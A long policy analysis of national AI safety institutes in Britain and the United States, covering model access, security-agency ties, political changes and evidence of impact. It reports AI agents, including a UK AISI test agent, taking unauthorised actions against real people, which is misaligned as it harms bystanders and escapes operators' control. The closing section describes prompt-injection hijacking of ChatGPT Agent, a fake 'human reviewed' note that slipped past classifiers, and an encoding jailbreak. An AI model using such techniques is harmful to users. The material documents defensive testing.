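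The incident report and the GPT-6 Astra results are much better evidence, because each named a company's newest model and described behaviour that would alarm customers. OpenAI kept cooperating, and UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute has therefore published damaging findings at least twice without losing access to OpenAI's models, but the consequences for its relationship with Anthropic are unclear.

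These cases show that developers don't control everything the institute publishes. They can't show how many awkward findings it has withheld, because outsiders can't count unpublished reports. A public list of every model tested, with the date and the reason for any missing report, would let outsiders check.

### Comparing the remedies

A legal right of access would do the most to remove developers' hold over an institute, because the institute could publish a harsh report and still get the next model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wanted a separate regulator to enforce the rules, UK AISI to supply technical evidence,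 and ministers to decide which risks were acceptable. This arrangement would also spare the testers from negotiating with companies they might later accuse.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published after Burnham appeared before MPs, says that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse.

A levy would make developers pay for testing without letting them choose whether to contribute. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already raises its budget from the firms it regulates. If six developers split UK AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million equally, each would pay £11 million, a small sum for a frontier company. The law would have to set the amount, and the money should go to the Treasury or a common fund so that no company could bargain over its share. However, a levy would not improve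 the institute's access to models, and its current tax funding is already independent of developers.

Publication duties are inexpensive and would reduce secrecy in both companies and governments. They would need exceptions for weapons information and faults that have not been fixed. If institutes had no right of access to models, these duties might also make some developers less willing to submit them, though a duty to name developers that refused would partly offset this.

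Cooling-off periods, which delay a move to a company after public service, are harder to justify for junior testers. British rules already allow the government to delay or restrict an official's new job for up to two years, but long bans would deter people who join for a short term. The institute could pay leavers while they wait. If 50 people left each year and received six months' pay at an average salary of £100,000, this would cost £2.5 million, about 4 per cent of the basic budget. For most leavers, a one-year ban on dealing with their old team would be enough. Directors and ministerial advisers should wait longer because they know the government's negotiating position.

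Private auditors could add testers without adding civil servants, and OpenAI has given some private organisations more access than it has publicly promised either government. But a company that selects and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one the next year. The same conflict of interest damaged the credit-rating agencies. A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy. Britain has made only a modest start on this. techUK, a technology industry body chosen to help carry out the country's plan for independent AI assurance, complains that the plan has no dedicated funding.

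## Ties to intelligence, defence and cyber agencies

Private auditors could not do all of an institute's work, because some tests depend on knowledge that governments keep secret. Suppose testers ask a model to find the mistake in a published method for making a nerve agent. Perhaps only a few government chemists know the right answer, and a tester without their help might mark a correct answer wrong. Similarly, intelligence agencies know which techniques hostile states use, so they can tell whether a model in a cyber test has found a new attack or repeated an old one.

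Security agencies also have computers and buildings approved for secret material, and they can act on an institute's findings. If an institute finds that a model can take over a company's network, it can't protect companies itself, but a cyber agency can tell thousands of them which weakness to fix first.

### Testing with secret material

The US institute's May 2026 agreements allow it to test models on classified systems with evaluators from other parts of government. NIST describes the arrangement only in outline, but secrecy requirements largely determine how such tests can work.

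If only the correct answer is secret, testers can send the question over an ordinary connection and mark the reply on a classified computer. The developer's servers record the question and the reply, but not the government's answer. This method doesn't work when testers have to react to what the model does, because a hint or a correction would reveal the answer. For long conversations and for agents, the model has to run on a classified system. The developer must then supply a copy or a secure connection, and its engineers may need clearance to repair the system.

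The results of a weapons test can be more sensitive than its questions, because a list of the questions a model answered correctly, with its answers, is in effect a set of instructions that government experts have checked. Officials with clearance could read the full report, while the public would get a general statement at most. The developer needs enough detail to fix the model, but if few of its engineers have clearance, the institute may be able to tell them only that answers about one class of chemicals were dangerous. With such a vague warning, the developer may block too many answers or too few.

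### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US institute borrows most of its weapons specialists from other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, with the NSA; the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health.

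The members jointly develop tests, assess risks, and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. An institute with a $10 million appropriation could not hire this range of experts itself, though the number of agencies doesn't show how much time their experts spend on testing.

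That month NIST also announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the institute the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the president gave the NSA the central role in cyber testing.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) in charge of frontier models. They had 60 days to complete two tasks.

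One task was to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies. The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

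Breaking Defense (2026) described this period as 30 days before publication, but the order counts back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Breaking Defense also wrote that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is true only in that the NSA can run its benchmark on any model already on sale. The order gives it no power to demand an unreleased one.

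NIST has a consulting role in both tasks, through the commerce secretary, but the NSA director need not consult it on the threshold. The order mentions neither the US institute nor TRAINS. NIST's director is now also the institute's acting director, so the consultation should still reach the institute's leadership. The Commerce Department has also kept some practical role, since it tested GPT-5.6 that summer before OpenAI released it publicly.

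Under the order's terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Lutnick therefore did not contradict the text of the order when he froze two Anthropic models under export law ten days later. Anthropic could not have relied on the order in court either, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

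Critics on the right and left say the scheme is voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary licensing" and cited the Anthropic freeze and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar argument once the framework was ready. The two June cases predate the framework, so they are better evidence of how hard the administration will press a developer than of how the framework operates, though any developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember them.

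### How far officials have carried it out

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July 2026 | The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July |
| Classified cyber benchmark | 1 August 2026 | Secret |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August 2026 | Complete, according to the White House, but still unpublished in mid-October |

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported a White House official's statement that the framework was complete by the deadline. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Outsiders can therefore confirm that a framework exists, but not that it works as the order intended.

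Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups had asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, which gives large companies a head start.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources agencies have for the benchmark. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

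The NSA could use the models as well as examine them. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. During early access, the NSA could hold a hacking tool that almost nobody else has. The order calls for requirements on how agencies may use the models they receive, but these are presumably in the unpublished framework.

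### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the order required. It collects reports of software flaws, including flaws that AI models find, and coordinates repairs. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks reports and removes duplicates before they enter VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Removing duplicates should help when several people use similar models to examine the same program and report the same flaw.

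Gold Eagle cannot force companies to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate, because the main federal protections for sharing vulnerability information ran only until 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

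The US institute has no announced role in Gold Eagle. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* names the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as the agencies involved. The order's paragraph on the clearinghouse adds the NSA and the national cyber director, but not the Commerce Department. Commerce's absence is a little odd, because NIST, which is part of the department, runs the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of known flaws.

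There is a case for keeping the institute out of daily operations, because it tests models and does not repair software. However, it measures which kinds of flaw the newest models can exploit, and defenders should usually repair those first. The institute may share these findings informally, but nothing in the order ensures that it does.

### UK AISI's security partners

In Britain, the civilian institute still leads testing, and no security agency has a role like the one the American order gives the NSA. When ministers renamed UK AISI in February 2025, they announced it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation. They also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

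Dstl's scientists at Porton Down work on defences against chemical and biological weapons, so they can judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. The Home Office knows what police encounter, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contributes knowledge of real attacks and advises the organisations that have to defend against them.

UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, but Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September 2026. A director from GCHQ knows whom to ask there and probably has a better chance of getting an answer. The institute may have lost that advantage when Beaumont was replaced, unless it has also built links at lower levels.

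Such links don't guarantee access to American models. British and American intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets since the 1940s, but in September 2026 the White House asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI.

### The new bodies in the October 2026 Budget

The Budget created three bodies whose work borders on UK AISI's. Professional Security gives the sums for the vulnerability centre and the agentic unit.

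| Body | Where it sits | Government money | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Independent non-profit | £100 million | Uses AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | NCSC | £70 million | Helps Britain understand and reduce its exposure to cyber attacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | Not yet clear | £40 million | Investigates and responds to incidents involving rogue agents |

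UK AISI tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, while the AI Biosecurity Lab will use models to defend against pathogens. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* names Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency as partners in the wider biosecurity programme. Keeping the lab separate from UK AISI is sensible because the lab's scientists will want models that are as good at biology as possible, and UK AISI has to assess when that ability becomes dangerous.

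UK AISI measures what AI models can do in cyber attacks, and the NERV Centre is to look for what those models could attack. In a series of internal government hackathons, officials have already used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software and then had them repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

The duties are least clear for incidents in which an AI agent attacks someone without being told to. Two weeks before the Budget, AI minister Kanishka Narayan asked the NCSC, UK AISI and the digital department to work out how to contain such incidents. Ministers now have to decide how the new unit fits in. It should probably be independent of UK AISI, because the institute would otherwise be investigating itself in cases like the one in July, when its own test agents took unauthorised actions against real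 people and organisations.

The unit will also need incident reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Narayan proposed changes to a cyber security bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that reporting is only under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services. Such a rule would have done little in the Medicare case, where the operators had not noticed the breach.

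Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a strategy of forming AI institutions outside existing departments. This describes the lab but not the NERV Centre. Separate bodies may recruit specialists more easily, but they will compete for the same few people. A model dangerous in both biology and cyber will also concern several of them at once.

### What security ties bring and what they cost

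Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that publishing the American benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test questions.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The teams that tested Llama in 2024 found the fault in their mathematics test only by exchanging code and transcripts. Far fewer people can check the NSA's benchmark, and engineers without clearance may not even learn the score of a model they built.

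Security agencies also tend to concentrate on the harms they exist to prevent. The American threshold depends on cyber ability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help novices grow a pathogen would fall below it. TRAINS would cover that model, but neither scheme is meant for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. UK AISI still has a broader remit, which includes work with Microsoft on how chatbots handle sensitive conversations.

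In the United States, companies are left to fill part of the gap. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, their internal controls are to cover biological and chemical threats as well as cyber attacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. Unlike TRAINS, which answers to the government, these auditors will answer to the companies that hire them.

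Defenders of the security ties can argue that a narrow institute with influence does more good than a broad one that ministers ignore. This has some merit because a prime minister will usually read a warning about an attack on hospitals before one about biased answers. But in Washington, much of the influence went to the NSA and CISA, even though the institute had brought both into joint testing 18 months before the order.

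Parliamentary oversight becomes harder too. Britain's freedom of information law does not cover GCHQ, and it exempts information that GCHQ supplies to other public bodies, including UK AISI. The MPs who question UK AISI don't normally see secret intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee does, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies. A test that UK AISI designed with the NCSC could therefore go without proper examination by either group.

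Governments could reduce this problem without publishing any dangerous questions. They could name the models they tested and give the number of tasks and attempts, the success rate and its margin of error. A few outside statisticians with security clearance could check the scoring and report their findings to a joint session of the two groups of MPs.

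## What changes of government did to the institutes

So far no government has closed a national AI institute, though Britain, the United States and South Korea have each changed governing party since founding one. The new British and American governments did change what their institutes work on, and the Trump administration has also intervened in who leads the American institute and what it publishes.

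| | Britain, July 2024 | Britain, autumn 2026 | United States, January 2025 | United States, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI |
| Mandate | Misuse, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | Security and crime, with bias left out | Safety, security and testing of models | National-security risks, foreign models, standards |
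| Leader | Ian Hogarth (chair) | Hogarth (chair), Henry de Zoete (director) | Elizabeth Kelly | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Money | £100 million in start-up funding | £60 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year | $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan over two years |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers | More than 100 technical researchers | Unclear | Less than a third of the British total |
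| Publications | First test results, without the models' names | Reports on named models | Joint reports on two American models | Guidance; no known model assessment since July |

### Britain under Labour

The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, eight months after founding the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and would need people who could test those models. It kept Hogarth as chair and later gave the institute four years of funding. De Zoete, the director by September 2026, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when the institute opened. Labour probably would not have chosen him if it had seen the institute as a Conservative project.

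Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, carried in ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), said the institute would study risks such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start.

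Those claims are hard to reconcile with the institute's early work. Its original list of subjects in 2023 included bias. In February 2024 it published a test in which a model gave different career advice to teenagers with the same interests, depending on how rich their parents were. Such unfair advice has little to do with national security, and the institute has written little about bias in its main publications since it changed its name.

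The institute continued other work on how AI affects society. In *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, Jennings-Trace saw the new name as a shift towards cybersecurity, explaining that "safety" had also covered misinformation and the effects of models on society. But in December 2025 the institute's researchers and academic colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

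Loss of control was not among the announcement's examples, but it became a large part of the institute's later work. The Alignment Project, the tests of unprompted attacks by GPT-6 Astra and the November 2026 letter to the prime minister all dealt with it. The new name was therefore a rather poor guide to what the institute published, except on bias.

Foreign policy may partly explain the name change. Three days earlier, at the Paris AI summit, US Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle presented the new name as a "logical next step" for British policy and did not mention the United States.

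In the ministerial changes of 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister and the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office. These changes had no obvious effect on its tests. The institute kept its name and published damaging results about GPT-6 Astra in September, and the October Budget promised it more money.

### The American institute in 2025

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US institute kept its legal powers, which came from NIST, but lost the presidential programme it had been set up to serve. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February and later joined Anthropic. The American delegation to the Paris summit included no one from the institute.

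The administration then dismissed many probationary employees across the government, including some at NIST. Probationary employees are mostly in their first year or two in a post, so such cuts are especially dangerous to a new body. It is unclear how many people the institute lost.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that standards imposed on that basis would no longer limit innovators. The centre would help American companies while ensuring that their systems met national-security standards.

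The mandate changed less than this language suggests. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the institute was already testing for under Biden. The voluntary agreements with developers also continued. But he added two tasks that would not have seemed to fit the original institute: assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

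In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI more work. The institute was to join developers in evaluating their frontier models for national-security risks, look for back doors in foreign systems, and help other agencies run their own evaluations. It was also to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's views, and to publish the results where appropriate. The administration had revoked Biden's order six months earlier but was now relying on the institute he had founded, whose budget remained $10 million a year.

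The new government changed what the public could learn about American models. The institute's last full report on an unreleased American model appears to be its December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. CAISI's later public assessments mostly covered Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, nobody had checked his publicly known work history, or thought it important, before he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan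 Times.

His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He left after about three months, and the government confirmed his departure on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held both posts in November.

Fall was in charge during the June dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that he was briefed on the technical findings and that his staff seem to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline. But the tests apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of an argument among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. A director with more experience in the job might have had more influence, though nobody in that argument was obliged to listen to the director.

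### What the institute stopped publishing

In May 2026 CAISI took down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had told it to while they finished an executive order, Hindustan Times reports. In June, shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments until agencies had carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

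The request came out of a rivalry within the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security officials to have more say in testing, which the order gave them. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Trump had been in office for almost 17 months by then, so a change of party cannot explain the halt.

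The institute published at least two more model assessments after the request.

| Date (2026) | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| June | White House asks CAISI to stop publishing assessments | |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| July | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents | Guidance |

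NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 17 July as the release date, nine days after the testers finished. Officials may never have meant the halt to cover Chinese models, or they may have allowed exceptions. Either explanation would fit the Action Plan, which specifically calls for publications about China's models.

The institute and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* dates the guide to 16 October and calls it the first government effort of its kind. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote three weeks later, on 8 November, that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

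The guide contains some original work, including a definition of a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. The AI system causes the problem, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, the guide treats the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident. Developers could use this distinction to keep comparable records of incidents.

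The institute seems to have stopped publishing assessments of named models. In November, neither its own page nor NIST's list of AI news showed any newer than July's. Both records were incomplete, since the institute's page left out the October guide and NIST's list left out the GLM-5.2 assessment. But the questions Congress began asking in August also suggest that the reports had stopped.

The original reason for the halt has weakened. Officials wanted it to last while agencies implemented the order, but the White House said in August that the testing framework was complete. If the halt was still in force in November, it had continued for three months after that part of the work ended. A guide is also a poor substitute for an assessment. Any developer can use a guide to learn how to contain an agent, but a hospital choosing between two models can't use it to find out which is safer.

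The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office withheld key documents about the framework from the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit. The administration had reached an agreement with the group in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Congress has had little more success getting answers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She gave Lutnick until 6 November to reply, according to the committee's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department, so it does not show that the department was especially secretive about the AI institute.

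### "Super intelligence"

The institute got its third name because Trump changed the government's word for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that he ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, except in documents prescribed by statute. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) links the new term to his meeting with technology executives on 29 September. By the next day, NIST had changed its general AI page to match, and by 16 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

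The second renaming mostly changed the vocabulary, unlike the first, which accompanied a change of policy. The institute's tasks are essentially those that Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human, but the new name does not mean that the institute tests only such systems or that the government thinks they exist.

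At the 29 September meeting Trump also signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies are to check their own models with help from auditors they hire. The Associated Press reports that the government has not explained how it will monitor them. It quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asking what role government testing has if companies set up internal evaluators or hire outside ones.

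CAISSI could check the auditors' work by repeating a sample of their tests. However, the published terms do not give it that job, and a $10 million budget would not cover many repeats.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies, consumers and religious organisations. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

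None of these six works for the Commerce Department, so the institute has no obvious advocate on the Force, though it may still supply evidence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael pushed model safety towards national security and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

### Reporting to the White House

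The Associated Press reported on 8 November that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. It cited two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISSI. This evidence is fairly thin, but it fits the earlier reports that White House officials told the institute what to take down and what not to publish.

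An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal one. Formally, CAISI's head answers to Lutnick, and Congress can question both of them about a report. But if a White House aide asks for changes before Lutnick sees it, there may be no record of who made them. Critics fear that officials could weaken findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also exaggerate a danger to justify action against a company they dislike, a reasonable worry given how Anthropic has been treated.

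Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. There is some support for this in Britain, where Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was the British institute's chief technology officer. But that institute kept publishing reports on named models, so outsiders could compare at least some of its findings with what ministers did.

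The institute's position was still unclear in early December. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA, a committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027, and the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the same day. CNA reported no role for the institute in this process.

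The midterm elections are likely to matter more. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that the party has promised to investigate AI companies. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which Lofgren could not do from the minority. They could ask for the halt order and a list of the assessments that the institute finished but did not publish.

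### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada and Japan have changed prime ministers without changing the governing party. Mark Carney promised the Canadian institute more money after succeeding Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal. Japan's institute opened under Fumio Kishida and has lasted through two more prime ministers from the same party, the latest of whom, Sanae Takaichi, wants to enlarge it. Both institutes kept their names. These cases show that a new leader can adopt a predecessor's project, but they are little evidence of how either institute would do if the opposition took power.

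South Korea is a better test. Its institute opened in late November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him within two weeks, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025. The institute kept working throughout. Lee's party had already voted to recognise it in the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 while the party held a majority.

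### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States has closed a similar expert body before. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute to advise it on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the OTA, which published about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In its last years the OTA cost about $22 million a year, more than twice the AI institute's current appropriation even before adjusting for inflation.

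Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own budget as an example to the rest of the government. Some Republicans had also disliked the OTA's sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans, and others complained that its studies took too long to be of use in votes. Stopping the OTA's funding was enough to close it in September 1995, and the law that created it is still in force.

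The OTA is an imperfect comparison for the AI institutes. It advised a legislature and did not test products, it had no secret knowledge that an army or intelligence agency needed, and no company depended on it. But its closure shows that a single budget can close a respected body with a statute and a bipartisan board.

### What protected the institutes

The OTA closed even though it had a statute, and the British and American institutes have survived without one, so a statute does not guarantee survival and has not so far been necessary for it. A statute could still protect an institute's purpose. Lutnick rewrote CAISI's mandate in a press release, but he could not have removed duties set by Congress.

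A separate budget line protects an institute only while legislators support the institute. Congress gave the American institute the same sum before and after Trump returned, which probably helped it through 2025. But a separate line also gives opponents a specific item to cut, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment. Britain's four-year allocation is no more secure, because ministers can move the money.

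NIST was a useful host because its legal powers and reputation did not depend on Biden, and it had a director who could take over when Fall left. But NIST belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president, and it could not keep Burns in his job or keep the assessments public. In Britain, by contrast, moving between departments does not seem to have harmed the institute, perhaps because both sets of ministers wanted it to do the same work.

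Developers' support has had limited effect. OpenAI spoke to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, but the institute's appropriation did not rise and the halt on publication went ahead. Developers may also care more about keeping a competent tester than about keeping its reports public, since they can read the findings on their own models anyway.

Both governments most likely kept their institutes because testing AI models is useful for security. A minister who dismisses work on bias as political still wants to know whether a model can hack into a power station. Britain's institute remained the main tester, but in Washington the security value of the work gave the NSA and the White House cyber office a reason to take over parts of it.

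The American institute has survived and still tests models, but it has lost two directors in a year and apparently stopped publishing model assessments. Even if H.R. 9363 gave the director control over publication, the director would be unlikely to publish a report that the White House wanted to keep secret, because the White House can remove a director after four days.

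## Judging whether the institutes work

An institute can survive for years without making AI any safer. Its successes are hard to see because they often involve preventing an attack or getting a developer to fix a fault in private. A year without a disaster could mean the tests were good, or only that nobody tried very hard to misuse the models.

Outsiders can count an institute's tests, check who uses its methods, look for changes developers made because of it, and ask whether ministers acted on its findings. This evidence doesn't measure how much harm the institute prevented, but a documented fix by a developer comes much closer to doing so than a count of tests.

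### Tests and tools

The US institute has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, and UK AISI has evaluated over 30 models. These totals show that both institutes have working teams and that developers give them access, but not whether developers act on the results. Evaluations that go wrong also count toward the totals, as UK AISI's July 2026 cyber evaluation presumably did.

Use by other testers is better evidence of quality. UK AISI gives away its Inspect software, and nobody has to use it. The US institute used an agent from Inspect to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the research organisation Epoch AI runs benchmarks with Inspect. The private tester METR switched to Inspect in January 2026, although it had its own testing software. The Network also based its first guide for evaluators on the US institute's AI 800-2. But good software doesn't guarantee good tests, since a team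 can design a task badly in Inspect as easily as in any other program.

### Faults that developers repaired

The most detailed public evidence of repairs comes from two accounts developers published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a customer's behalf. In July the testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text on a web page or in a file gives the agent false instructions. This combination could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the customer on any site where the customer had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

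The institute had seen the agent early, but it made these attacks on the released product, so customers were exposed to the flaws for a while. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, while OpenAI says the institute's testers thought so. If CyberScoop is right, the institute found a danger that the company had dismissed, which would be stronger evidence of the institute's value.

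From May to August 2025, UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for release. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some showed that dangerous material could pass in or out of the product without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this, and also retrained some of its classifiers. Much of this work was on prototypes, so some fixes probably came before release, though OpenAI does not date them individually.

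Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The government testers found that they could get material past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by encoding them, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic says that testers found faults both before and after deployment, but doesn't specify when they found these two.

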